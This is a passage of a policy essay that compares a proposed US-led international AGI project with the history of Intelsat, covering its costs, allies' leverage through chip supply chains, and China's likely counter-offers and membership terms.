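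The project would also cost far more than Intelsat did. MacAskill estimates that the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. At that price, the United States would contribute roughly $520 billion and the other eight founders a combined total of about $150 billion. The larger possible gains could make these sums acceptable, but legislatures would have to approve the spending before anyone knew whether the project would work.

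Temporary terms would also be riskier for America's partners this time. European governments signed in 1964 because they expected to be stronger when they negotiated again. MacAskill's treaty could delay the permanent arrangements until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever came first. By then AGI might have made the United States far more powerful than its partners, in which case Washington would have little reason to give up its majority.

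Allies do have one advantage they lacked in the 1960s, when American satellite engineers did not depend on foreign technology. American AI companies now need chips from Taiwan and chip-making machines from the Netherlands. MacAskill suggests that allies could threaten to withhold such supplies, sell them to China or build their own AGI. He accepts that these threats seem unlikely today, but thinks governments would act differently if they believed AGI was close and feared losing all their power. Allies would have the most influence before the project started, because the United States would depend less on their supplies once it had enough chips.

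A promise to humanity would not correct this imbalance. Intelsat's members gained real influence from the votes American negotiators conceded and from the promise to renegotiate. In MacAskill's plan, members' influence would have to come from the votes, the shutdown switches and the divided models. A government invited to join should therefore pay more attention to those provisions than to the project's stated purpose.

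### What China could offer instead

China would receive about 1% of the equity from the reserve if it stopped training frontier models. It could buy more as an ordinary member, but the United States would keep its majority. The Soviet Union lost little by staying out of Intelsat, because most of its long-distance calls were domestic and it was behind in the technology. China has its own frontier companies and is only months behind the United States, so it would give up much more by joining than the Soviet Union would have.

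China would probably respond with a universal offer. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that in July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese resolution on helping countries develop AI skills and infrastructure. China's Global AI Governance Initiative also lists "shared benefits" among its principles, according to Dennis and colleagues. Through the organisation it founded with 28 other countries in 2026, China could offer equal votes, which American officials refused to consider in 1962, along with models that members could run themselves. This offer would be much more attractive than Intersputnik was.

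A different proposed treaty would treat the United States and China as equals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an executive council that would initially have only those two members, and both would have to agree to any new action. China might value that veto more than a 1% stake. But the treaty is meant to limit AI development, and other countries would start with no seat on the council.

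The People's Republic of China joined Intelsat in August 1977, eight months after Taiwan left. MacAskill would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership easier, despite the importance of Taiwan's chip factories. But when China joined Intelsat, the United States had already lost its majority, and members could run their own satellites after consulting the organisation. The AGI project would ask China to join under an American majority and give up its own frontier models.
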